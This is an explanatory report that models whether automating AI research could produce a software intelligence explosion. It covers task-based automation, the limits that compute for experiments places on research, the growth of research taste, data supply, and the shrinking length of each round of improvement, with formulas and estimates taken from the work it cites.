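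Tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that researchers pick up from experience and seldom write down, may be a further limit. The strongest human experts in TasteVal began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. AI systems could probably learn habits like this one, which are easy to describe once noticed. Judgement about which methods will work is harder to pass on, because it comes from having seen many experiments and becomes less reliable in areas where nobody has run any. AI systems doing research would then need a steady supply of new experiments just to keep their judgement up to date. However, they would have a large advantage over people, because a company could train every copy on what all the others had learned.

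## When AI can do some research tasks but not others

The formulas so far treat research as a single kind of work. In practice, an AI system can write most of a company's code and still fail to solve debugging problems that experienced researchers can. Economists represent this unevenness with task models, in which research consists of many tasks, AI can do a share α of them, and people have to do the rest.

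The gain from automating part of the work depends on how well more of one task can make up for less of another. Aghion and colleagues assume that it does so poorly, which means the tasks that improve least limit total output. A laboratory that gets a thousand times as much code, but no more good decisions about what to test, does far less than a thousand times as much research. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Aghion and colleagues suggest computing as a cautionary example. The fastest computer of 2016 did about 10^11 times as many operations per second as the one British codebreakers used in 1943, yet economic growth did not speed up. Other things an economy needs, such as power plants, had improved far less.

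Automating some research tasks helps because it frees people for the tasks that remain. If AI takes over half the tasks, the same researchers can spend twice as long on each of the others. Doing this once raises the amount of research, but the growth rate later returns to its old level. If AI takes over a constant 10 per cent of the remaining human tasks every year, a fixed number of people can do the work of a steadily growing number. Progress can then be exponential even though some tasks always need people. For growth to explode, the share of remaining tasks automated each year would have to keep rising.

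### The human-task ceiling

Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, applies this framework to AI research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. A company has L human researchers and a fixed stock of chips K, which supplies AI labour equal to K·A researchers. The company divides both among the tasks so as to get as much research as possible. As long as AI labour is plentiful enough, people do only the tasks that AI can't do, and research effort is:

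R = [α^(1/σ) · (K·A)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily one task can replace another. At 0, tasks must be combined in fixed proportions, so more of one is useless without more of the others. Tadepalli considers values below 1, for which every task remains essential.

The exponent on K·A inside the bracket is negative, so that term shrinks towards zero as AI labour grows. With unlimited AI labour, research effort reaches a ceiling:

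R_max = L · (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Suppose AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks. If σ is 0, the ceiling is ten times what people could do alone, because they can put ten times as much work into each remaining task. If σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli takes from GATE, the ceiling is about 370 times what they could do alone. People can still put ten times as much work into each remaining task, and abundant work on the automated tasks partly makes up for the scarce human work, which raises the ceiling by another factor of 37.

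The table shows research effort as a multiple of what the people could do alone, with σ at 0.61. A company with a finite number of chips would get less.

| AI labour compared with human labour | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 | α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 | 207 | 959 |
| unlimited | 5.9 | 370 | 134,000 |

When AI can do only half the tasks, increasing AI labour from ten times human labour to an unlimited amount raises research effort by less than 40 per cent. When AI labour is only ten times human labour, increasing the share of tasks AI can do from 90 to 99 per cent barely increases research effort. AI labour is then divided among so many tasks that the company does best to put some people back on tasks that AI could do.

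The formula assumes that any researcher can move to any remaining task. If the last human task were choosing research directions, a company would get the full gain only if all its programmers became good research directors.

### What self-sustaining acceleration requires

In the simple loop, only AI labour grows as algorithms improve. In Tadepalli's model, α rises too. The share of tasks left to people falls by a constant proportion with each doubling of efficiency:

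1 − α = A^(−μ)

If μ is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the human share. (Tadepalli's own equations make efficiency and α both depend on a general level of technology. That level has no natural unit, so we can measure it by efficiency without changing his results.)

As A rises, AI labour grows in proportion to A, and the human-task ceiling grows in proportion to A^(μ/(1−σ)). Research effort eventually follows the slower of the two. The research production equation then gives one of these long-run results:

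- If AI labour is the limit, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β).
- If human tasks are the limit, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λμ/(1−σ) − β).

Growth keeps accelerating only if both exponents are positive, which means:

λ/β > 1 and λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

Tadepalli calls λ/β the efficiency returns, which is the same r as in the simple loop. He calls λμ/((1−σ)β) the capability returns, the number of times the ceiling doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. A surplus in one cannot make up for a shortfall in the other.

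With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the efficiency returns are 1.2, so the efficiency condition holds. The capability condition then requires each doubling of efficiency to automate at least 20 per cent of the tasks people still do if σ is 0.61, and at least 44 per cent if σ is 0.

Efficiency alone isn't enough because the tasks that AI can't do increasingly limit research. These tasks set a ceiling on research effort, however many AI researchers the chips can run. If that ceiling rises too slowly to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements, growth slows.

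Greater capability alone is not enough, because automating another task doesn't create any more AI researchers. The company has to spread the existing ones over more tasks, so total research effort can never exceed L + K·A, even if AI can do everything. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth. Without them, the AI workforce stays the same size while improvements get harder to find.

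Both conditions describe the long run, and growth can accelerate for a while even if one of them fails. Suppose r is 0.9, λ is 0.6, and each doubling of efficiency automates 58 per cent of the remaining human tasks. If AI labour is ten times human labour when α is 0.5, the growth rate of efficiency rises by about 44 per cent by the time α reaches 0.9. The growth rate is falling again by the time α reaches 0.99, because AI labour has become the limiting factor. An observer who saw only the early acceleration would have no evidence that it would last.

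### Estimating the two returns

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns at 1.07, using the usual ratio of the growth rate of efficiency to that of research effort. He puts the continuous growth rates at 0.92 and 0.86 a year, which means efficiency grows roughly 2.5-fold a year and research effort roughly 2.4-fold. The efficiency figure is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to one based on the price of running openly available models, because the number of AI researchers depends on running costs. The other three concern training.

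The capability returns are harder to estimate because nobody has published a list showing which AI research tasks AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but it has released only the totals. Tadepalli instead infers the growth of α from METR's time horizons, which are the lengths of tasks that AI systems complete with a 50% success rate.

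He assumes that a system with time horizon h can do every task that takes a human expert less time than h, and no longer task. He weights tasks by the hours people spend on them, so α is the share of working hours that go to tasks shorter than h. Beyond a length of four hours, he assumes that task lengths follow a Pareto distribution, a pattern with a few very long tasks and many shorter ones. The human share is then:

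1 − α ∝ h^(−k)

Tadepalli estimates k at 1.31 from the tasks in METR's suite that have measured human times. At that value, each doubling of the time horizon automates 60 per cent of the remaining human work, whatever the starting point.

Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, a continuous growth rate (g_h) of 1.93 a year. Some of that came from larger training runs, which would stop growing if the stock of chips were fixed, so Tadepalli counts only the share s that he attributes to software, 46 per cent. With g_R as the growth rate of research effort:

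capability returns = (k · s · g_h) / ((1−σ) · g_R) = 3.45

To allow for uncertainty, he repeated the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges.

| | Baseline | Median | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

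Both conditions held in 49 per cent of draws. The efficiency condition alone failed in 37 per cent, the capability condition alone in 7 per cent, and both in another 7 per cent. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest growth in efficiency led to a software explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

The 49 per cent is how often the conditions hold across ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. It assumes the model is correct, so it is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. The baseline is so close to the threshold that modest changes in the inputs would move the percentage a good deal. For example, without one of the four efficiency estimates, the 9 per cent a year for scale-independent gains, the baseline efficiency returns would be about 1.26. Giving that estimate more weight could easily push them below 1. The 95 per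 cent range for efficiency growth, 0.42 to 2.02 a year, does not include this estimate, because Tadepalli averaged the uncertainty within each source and left out the disagreement between them.

His finding that efficiency is the tighter limit looks more robust. Efficiency returns were the smaller of the two in 80 per cent of draws. Both returns have the growth of research effort in the denominator, so an error in that input cannot change which is smaller.

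The capability estimate is less secure than its high value suggests. At the baseline rates, the growth of time horizons from all causes would automate about 92 per cent of the remaining human work every year, which implies a fall of about 65 per cent in five months. In the Anthropic figures that Chan and colleagues cite, the share of research and development work that people still did or closely supervised fell by only a quarter in about that time. If we put Anthropic's rate into the formula and keep the other inputs, the capability returns fall from 3.45 to roughly 0.96. This comparison is crude, because a company may be slow to hand over work that AI can already do, and the Pareto distribution is meant for long tasks. But it shows that capability could also be the limit.

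### How far the assumptions hold

Only 15 of the tasks used to estimate k take people longer than four hours, and the longest takes 18.5 hours. If Tadepalli starts the fit at one hour instead, k falls to 0.52, so doubling the time horizon automates only 30 per cent of the remaining work. With the other inputs at their baselines, the capability returns would be about 1.4.

The choice of trend matters less. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, time horizons have grown about 40 per cent faster since October 2024, which supports using recent data. METR's slower trend for 2019 to 2025, a doubling every 196 days, would still give capability returns of about 2.3.

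No one has estimated σ for AI research tasks. The value of 0.61 comes from an economic model that relies on evidence about capital and labour in general. With no substitution, the baseline capability returns would fall to about 1.35.

Using a single threshold for task length is more questionable, because research can be hard for AI for reasons other than length. METR's tasks are clearly scoped and automatically scored, and on average they had only about three of the 16 kinds of real-world messiness that METR rated them for. Deciding which of two experiments to run may take a person ten minutes and still be beyond an AI system that can complete software tasks that take a person a day. Time horizons could then grow indefinitely without that decision being automated. If such decisions made up 2 per cent of research, α could never exceed 0.98. Research would be limited to 50 times what the people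 could do alone if σ is 0, and about 23,000 times if σ is 0.61. Acceleration would eventually stop in both cases, but AI might improve enormously first if σ is 0.61.

Research may also create new work for people. Aghion and colleagues discuss the possibility that new tasks appear in an economy as quickly as old ones are automated, which would keep the automated share constant. In AI research, one new task could be checking the work of thousands of automated researchers.

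METR found the same doubling time for the horizon at 80 per cent success as at 50 per cent. A company can't rely on a system that fails half the time, but requiring a higher success rate delays the automation of any given task without changing the growth rate that enters the formula.

Tadepalli objects to treating a crowd of weak researchers as equal to one very good one, but his model makes the same assumption within each task by treating doing a task better as doing it more efficiently. This is more reasonable for fixing a bug than for choosing a research direction, where many poor attempts may never add up to one good choice. It also means that research taste far beyond the human level appears only as a gain in efficiency, so the model cannot separately represent an explosion driven by better judgement. This limitation matters a good deal if the recent trend in TasteVal continues.

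The elasticities also have to stay constant while efficiency rises by many orders of magnitude, and Cunningham and colleagues give a reason why they might not. Suppose building a model involves two processes that each take half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power at all, overall efficiency would only double. Some processes also have natural limits. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making models cheaper to run, and least with new architectures. So even if AI can do every task in one part of the research, partial automation can still hold back progress if that part runs out of improvements.

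The limits on simultaneous research that Ho and Whitfill raised make a constant λ doubtful. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* also rejects a constant λ, though its author still thinks automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion. If λ falls as the AI workforce grows, both conditions become harder to meet.

Tadepalli's K is only the computing power used to run AI researchers. He leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which he considers one of the largest potential bottlenecks, so he is assuming that it never runs short, even in draws that meet both conditions.

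### Starting from full automation instead

Forethought begins its analysis at the point where AI can do all AI research. Human tasks then no longer limit growth, and whether it accelerates depends only on r. In Tadepalli's model, α approaches 1 without ever reaching it, but growth can still become infinite at a finite date. This is consistent with Aghion and colleagues, who ruled out an explosion when machines do a fixed share of the tasks. In Tadepalli's model the human share keeps shrinking, and it shrinks faster as AI improves. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for an economy with several linked areas of research. In its model, bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if tasks are automated fast enough.

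In both approaches, a software explosion can last only if r is above 1, so the uncertainty about past efficiency growth affects them equally. The task model also describes the period before full automation, when companies can still observe how fast the human share is falling. Tadepalli acknowledges that it is not suited to the period after full automation.

It also helps to explain why Cunningham and colleagues could judge the loop too weak in September 2026 while Tadepalli's baseline meets both conditions. Cunningham and colleagues based their judgment on how research effort responded to better AI in recent years, when people still did many of the tasks. Tadepalli's conditions apply to the limit where people do almost none, so a loop can be too weak at first and become self-sustaining later.

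Full automation would also be less sudden if AI took over the tasks gradually. Suppose a company has a thousand times as much AI labour as human labour, and σ is 0.61. If AI went from doing half the tasks to doing all of them in one step, research effort would rise about 170-fold. If AI were already doing 90 per cent of the tasks, the rise would be less than fivefold. At 99 per cent, it would be only about 4 per cent, because nearly all of the gain would already have happened.

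## Whether computing power for experiments limits research

An AI system that could do every research task would still need computing power to test its ideas. Researchers can seldom predict whether a new architecture or a different mix of data will improve a model, so they train models with and without the change and compare them. In a software explosion, the number of AI researchers multiplies while the number of chips stays the same, so each researcher has less and less computing power for experiments.

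Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains why limited computing power for experiments might stop an explosion. Good researchers waste fewer experiments, but once they choose and design every experiment as well as possible, adding researchers doesn't help. Progress could still be very fast at that point. It would then slow down because ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more experiments than the last. In the research production equation, effort R stops growing while A^(−β) keeps shrinking.

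### Combining labour and experiments

How serious the limit is depends on how well extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. Economists describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Let N be all research labour, human and AI, and let E be experiment compute, both set to 1 at today's level. Research effort is:

R = [w · E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−w) · N^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

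The weight w is the elasticity of effort to experiment compute at the starting point. Here σ measures how easily labour can replace experiments, whereas in the task model it measured how easily one task can replace another. The function has these special cases:

- If σ is 0, effort equals the smaller of E and N, so extra labour is useless without extra experiments.
- If σ is between 0 and 1, extra labour helps, but with E fixed at 1, effort can never exceed w^(−σ/(1−σ)).
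- If σ is 1, the function becomes R = E^w · N^(1−w), which economists call Cobb–Douglas. Effort has no ceiling, but each doubling of labour raises it by less than a doubling.
- If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of experiments.

Suppose labour rises tenfold, experiment compute stays fixed and the two have equal weights. With σ at 1, effort rises by a factor of 10^0.5, or 3.2. With σ at 0.5, it rises by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or 1.8, and no amount of labour can raise that factor above 2.

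| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 270 | no limit |

The rows differ by just over a factor of two after labour increases tenfold, but by more than a factor of 100 after it increases a thousandfold. A company in the early stages of automation could therefore easily misjudge how severely computing power will limit its research later.

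Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when growth becomes explosive if AI can fully replace human researchers and the stock of chips is fixed. If σ is above 1, the condition is the familiar λ/β > 1. If σ is 1, it becomes (1−w)·λ/β > 1. If σ is below 1, effort has a ceiling, so growth can keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that improvements get easier to find as efficiency rises. Even a fixed team of people would then make ever faster progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

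A ceiling matters less if it is very high. Forethought reports that estimates from other parts of the economy put σ between about 0.45 and 0.87. With equal weights, those values limit effort to between about 2 and 100 times today's level. Epoch AI cited a value of 0.7 for US manufacturing, which gives a ceiling of about five times today's level. Forethought finds any ceiling below ten implausible for AI research, because an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could improve so much, and thinks σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1. It treats these ceilings as limits on the pace of progress itself, which assumes λ is 1. If λ is 0.6, a 32-fold ceiling on effort allows progress only eight times as fast.

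The economic estimates are a poor guide in any case, because they typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and they measure the effect of more workers, not better ones. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster a company would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast.

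### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ for AI research from the spending choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 yearly observations. If companies minimise their costs, the ratio of experiment compute to researchers follows the equation:

ln(E/L) = constant + σ · ln(wage / price of compute)

Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers. σ is 0 if a company keeps using the same amount of computing per researcher, 1 if it uses ten times as much, and 2 if it uses a hundred times as much.

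The model has two versions, which give opposite results. In the first, the research input is the raw amount of computing power. The second assumes that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the company's largest training runs. Its research input is proportional to E/T, the number of such experiments the company can run, and its equation includes training compute as an extra variable.

| Data used | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
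|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different measure of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The main estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken at face value, this result would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

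The results differ because, relative to wages, computation became much cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Companies bought far more computation per researcher, as they would if it could easily replace labour. Each near-frontier experiment became more expensive because frontier training runs grew faster than computation got cheaper. Companies kept paying for these experiments instead of switching to more labour, which suggests that labour is a poor replacement for them.

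Neither estimate is strong evidence. Companies rarely disclose how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant and could make the second estimate badly wrong. When the equation includes training compute, only changes in headcount determine σ.

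They also argue that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the equation should not change the estimate. That test is not very informative here, because training compute in these data is research compute multiplied by three. The first estimate falls to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold, with a different measure of compute prices. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

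### The correction to the returns

Ho and Whitfill had no reliable estimate of σ, so they used the intermediate case, Cobb–Douglas, to correct their estimates of r. They set the weight on experiments to two-thirds, their estimate of computing power's share of research spending. With experiment compute fixed, doubling the AI workforce raises research effort by only 26 per cent, and the effective returns are a third of r. The central estimate falls from 1.9 to 0.6 for language models and from 1.3 to 0.4 for computer vision. An explosion would require r to exceed 3, close to the upper end of the interval for language models.

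With this correction, the model predicts that progress slows down instead of speeding up. Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's estimates of λ and β across three fields and, ignoring any limit on experiments, found that each doubling of efficiency would take 24 per cent less time than the one before. Progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. With the two-thirds weight applied to the same numbers, each doubling would take 46 per cent more time than the one before.

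Full automation could still bring a large initial jump in the speed of progress. With these weights and λ at 0.6, a thousandfold increase in labour raises research effort tenfold and makes progress four times as fast. Without the limit on experiments, progress would be 63 times as fast.

### Whether experiments get cheaper

The correction holds the number of experiments fixed, but a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments as algorithms improve. Forethought considers this a fundamental flaw in the objection. If doubling efficiency halves the computing power needed to run both an AI researcher and an experiment, the company can run twice as many of each. Research effort then doubles whatever the value of σ, and the condition for acceleration is again r > 1.

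This works only if experiments can stay the same size while the frontier advances. As Whitfill and Wu point out, better algorithms make the largest training runs more effective in the same proportion as the experiments. Suppose a company has enough computing power for 100 experiments, each using 1 per cent as much as its largest run. After efficiency doubles, it can still run only 100 experiments of that relative size, though each one trains a better model. It could instead run 200 experiments at the old level of capability, but their results might not hold at the new one. According to Chan and colleagues, nobody knows whether experiments must grow in proportion to frontier runs, but the limited evidence suggests that a software explosion is impossible if they must.

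The evidence is mixed on whether small experiments can replace large ones. Researchers use scaling laws, which are curves fitted to the results of small training runs, to predict the performance of larger ones. But some ideas help much less in small models than in large ones, as Gundlach and colleagues found with the Transformer. A company that tested only small models might reject such an idea, or adopt another whose benefit disappears in large models.

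Extrapolating from small runs does not remove the limit if the method doesn't improve. In Whitfill and Wu's model, researchers who can learn from runs a thousandth the size of a frontier run get a thousand times as many experiments, but only once. To keep up with a growing AI workforce, they would have to learn from smaller and smaller fractions of a frontier run. More research could plausibly improve extrapolation in this way.

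Forethought also argues that past progress contradicts the objection. Over the past decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is good evidence against the extreme case in which only near-frontier experiments matter and labour cannot replace them. It is weaker evidence about a future with a fixed supply of chips, because part of the past gain in efficiency depended on larger training runs.

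### Getting more from each experiment

Better research taste acts like extra computing power for experiments, so we can add Jaffe and Sherburn's multiplier to the production function. If taste rises in proportion to A^q, as in the earlier section on intelligence, the effective supply of experiments does too, even with a fixed number of chips. The table shows how high the returns to research must then be for progress to accelerate. The Cobb–Douglas case puts a weight of two-thirds on experiments.

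| Growth of taste | q | r needed if σ = 1 | r needed if σ is below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 3.0 | impossible |
| TasteVal up to December 2025 | 0.29 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| Kokotajlo's estimates | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| TasteVal since December 2025 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.02 |

The limit on experiments almost disappears if the calculation uses the most recent trend. But that trend covers a short period, and the calculation assumes that a gain in efficiency provides both better researchers and more of them. TasteVal also allowed only one experiment at a time, while a large company runs many at once. With more chips, the company can test more ideas in each round, but it doesn't get more rounds in which to learn from the results. Jaffe and Sherburn think taste probably improves faster when many experiments run at once, but they did not test this.

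AI researchers can also skip experiments whose results they can predict. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that, if past improvement continues, by October 2030 AI systems will have closed 90 per cent of the gap between a naive guess and the best possible forecast. That would make many routine tests unnecessary. It would help less with unfamiliar methods, because the systems have little information about them.

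Cutting waste would give a smaller, one-time gain. *ComputeWise* (2026) measured how AI agents used simulated chips in nine research tasks. Needed work took 52 per cent of the chip time, unneeded work took 22 per cent, and the chips were idle for the other 26 per cent. Eliminating the unneeded work and idle time would therefore almost double the useful work from the same chips. The study kept only tasks in which agents persistently wasted time, so the typical gain is probably smaller.

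Computing power is not yet the main limit for some of today's AI research agents. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) gave OpenAI's Codex agent more powerful chips for eight research projects. The chips brought no consistent improvement, and the average score from an automated reviewer went from 4.51 to 4.26. The study concluded that poor experiment design was holding the agent back. A better researcher might still benefit from more computing power. As researchers become more skilful and numerous, experiments are more likely to be the scarce input.

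Costs in TasteVal illustrate the shift. An expert's run cost $9,123 on average, of which the 40 hours of chip time made up at most about 1 per cent. A run by Opus 5.5 cost $282, and chip time could account for about a third of that. Labour in the Opus 5.5 runs is already so cheap that reducing its cost further would save little.

Forethought adds that companies need only one way of improving AI that avoids the limit. They could work on scaffolding or other improvements that need few large experiments, and concentrate on whichever made the best use of abundant labour. Economies seem to replace one input with another more easily in the longer run, perhaps because firms invent new ways of working. Fast AI researchers might reorganise their work within weeks. But the improvements that need few large experiments could run out.

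Forethought's author weighed these arguments in 2025 and estimated a 10 to 40 per cent chance of a software explosion despite limited computing power for experiments. He defined an explosion as effective training compute rising at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

### Data as a second limit

AI systems also need data to learn from. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for systems more capable than themselves. In mathematics and coding, companies have partly avoided this problem by letting models attempt tasks and learn from automatic checks of the results.

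The same method suits much of AI research, where a system can test a change and measure the effect. It suits biology less well, because feedback there may require slow and costly laboratory work. Generating and checking data also takes computing power, so when the stock of chips is fixed, the method leaves less computing power for experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish two ways to improve data. Better filtering of pretraining text seems to give a one-time boost, whereas AI systems might keep producing better training tasks. If most past gains came from filtering, historical estimates of r would be too high for future progress.

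### A trial of labour and computing power

The most direct way to measure σ would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. Some teams would get twice the usual labour, some twice the usual compute, some twice both, and some the usual amounts. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort, so the extra progress in that group would give an estimate of λ. Comparing the groups that got more of only one input would then help separate the weight w from σ.

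Doubling an input would probably be too small a change to tell different values of σ apart. With equal weights, twice the labour raises effort by 33 per cent if σ is 0.5, 41 per cent if σ is 1, and 46 per cent if σ is 2. Random differences between teams could easily hide gaps that small. For the same values of σ, a hundredfold increase in labour would multiply effort by about 2, 10 and 30. No company could hire enough people for such a trial, but it could run that many AI researchers. *RSIGym* (2026) provides a small-scale environment for part of this work, in which an AI agent uses a set budget to generate data, train models and evaluate them. Experimenters can change the budget and keep everything else the same.

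As a much cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues also propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Managers know their own bottlenecks, but few have experienced a hundredfold change in either.

A trial would also need the tests at different scales that Ho and Whitfill propose. Without them, it could show that labour easily replaces experiments in improving small models, but not whether the same is true for frontier models.

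## How long each round of improvement takes

In the research production equation, every improvement feeds back into research immediately. In practice, a company has to train a new AI system, test it and put it to work before that system can help build the next one. Ord calls the time one cycle takes the generation time, a term from the study of populations and epidemics.

A smooth equation is accurate enough when each round of improvement is short compared with the time AI takes to improve noticeably. Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker 30 metres away builds in steps of about a tenth of a second, which a smooth curve describes well. The equation is less accurate if rounds take several months and it predicts that efficiency will double every few weeks.

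### Rounds that keep getting shorter

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years while people do the research. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the cost would halve every two years. In Ord's simplified version, AI does all the research on chips, and each doubling of chip speed makes the AI researchers twice as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first doubling takes two years, the whole infinite series takes four.

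Solomonoff's own equations also include spending on machines. If yearly spending initially buys a tenth of the human research community's capacity, his equations reach infinity after about 11 years. Ten times the spending shortens this to about four and a half years, and a tenth of the spending lengthens it to about 21. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but he thought growth of at least a hundredfold was very likely in those 11 years.

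In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) looked for the weakest feedback between knowledge and computer speed that would still produce a singularity, where growth reaches infinity in a finite time. He first assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed. This gives a singularity, but he rejected the assumption as too optimistic because new methods often make old ones obsolete. If speed rises only in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential. To his surprise, the singularity returned when speed rose with the square of knowledge.

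The same difference appears in a series of rounds. If the n-th generation of machines works n times as fast as the first, the total length of the rounds grows without limit. If it works n² times as fast, the rounds take 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and together they take only 1.64 times as long as the first. For the total time to be finite, speed therefore has to grow slightly faster than n, but it does not have to grow exponentially, as it does in Solomonoff's example.

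### Acceleration without a date of divergence

In the simple loop, new efficiency per month is proportional to a power of A. Any exponent above 1 makes growth singular, so a power law cannot represent growth that accelerates for ever without diverging. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found equations that can, and Ord develops one of them:

dA/dt = A · log A

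The growth rate of A is then log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. If A takes one unit of time to rise from 10 to 100, it takes another to reach 10,000 and a third to reach 100 million. The number of zeros doubles each time, but A remains finite at every date.

If dA/dt = f(A), each small gain dA takes time dA/f(A), so the time for A to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A). For f(A) = A^1.1, the integral is finite. For f(A) = A · log A, the integral up to A grows as log log A, which increases extremely slowly but has no limit. Raising the logarithm to any power above 1 makes the integral finite again.

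Growth of this kind could occur if A researchers each produced an amount proportional to log A because they learned a little from one another's work. Ord considers this plausible, but duplicated work or harder problems could easily move growth outside this narrow range. The range is much wider when the model includes separate rounds.

### Ord's condition for singular growth

Let τ₁, τ₂, τ₃ and so on be the generation times, and let A_n be efficiency after n rounds. (Ord applies the argument to capability, but it is the same for efficiency.) Ord proves that growth is singular if and only if both of these conditions hold:

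- The sum τ₁ + τ₂ + τ₃ + … is finite.
- A_n grows without limit as n rises.

If the sum is infinite, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date. If the sum is finite, infinitely many rounds finish by a certain date, and by then A has passed every finite level.

A fixed generation time rules out singular growth, however large the gains. Suppose each round takes three months and squares A. Starting from 10, A reaches 10^16 after one year and 10^256 after two, but it never becomes infinite. A minimum generation time also rules out singular growth, because A can grow no faster than if every round took the minimum.

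In this example the doubling time of A halves with every round and approaches zero, so growth accelerates. But A can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time also shrinks.

Singular growth can also be very slow. Suppose A starts at 1, and the n-th round takes 1/n^1.01 months and adds 1/n to A. Both conditions hold, and A becomes infinite after about 100 months, but a month before that it is only about 460. Knowing that growth is singular is therefore little help in predicting how far AI will improve in the next few years.

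### Four phases

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades, and improving pretraining takes months. An AI agent can redesign its own scaffolding in seconds, but that changes only a small part of the system. If the model itself stayed the same, the gains would therefore probably run out soon.

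If there is a minimum generation time and each round improves AI by a constant proportion, an explosion goes through four phases:

1. People do the research, and growth is exponential but slow.
2. AI does more and more of the work, so the rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length, and growth is exponential again but much faster.
4. Improvement slows towards a plateau as AI approaches some limit.

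For example, suppose each round raises efficiency by 50 per cent, the first takes a year, and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. With no minimum length for a round, infinitely many rounds fit into ten years, and efficiency becomes infinite. With a minimum of one month, growth is the same for a little over nine years, by which time efficiency has risen about 17,000-fold. The rounds then stop shrinking and efficiency grows by a factor of 130 a year, so at the ten-year mark it has risen about 650,000-fold.

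The constant gain per round in the third phase is an assumption. In the simple loop with a fixed generation time, it holds only if returns to research, r, are exactly 1. If r were higher, each round would bring a larger gain than the last, and growth would keep accelerating without reaching infinity in a finite time. If r were lower, the gains would shrink and growth would slow.

### Waiting for training runs

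Training is the most obvious delay in a software explosion. Forethought argues that it would probably slow an explosion but not prevent one, because more efficient methods can also make training faster. Suppose training runs take two months and methods become 30 times as efficient. A company could use a threefold gain to cut the run to about three weeks and the remaining tenfold gain to train a more capable model. Companies also have a reason to choose shorter runs when progress is fast, because new models soon become outdated.

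Forethought adds that progress could become extremely fast if each run were somewhat shorter than the last. Ord's condition for singular growth is stricter, since it requires the runs to shrink quickly enough for their total length to be finite, and every other step in the loop to shrink as well.

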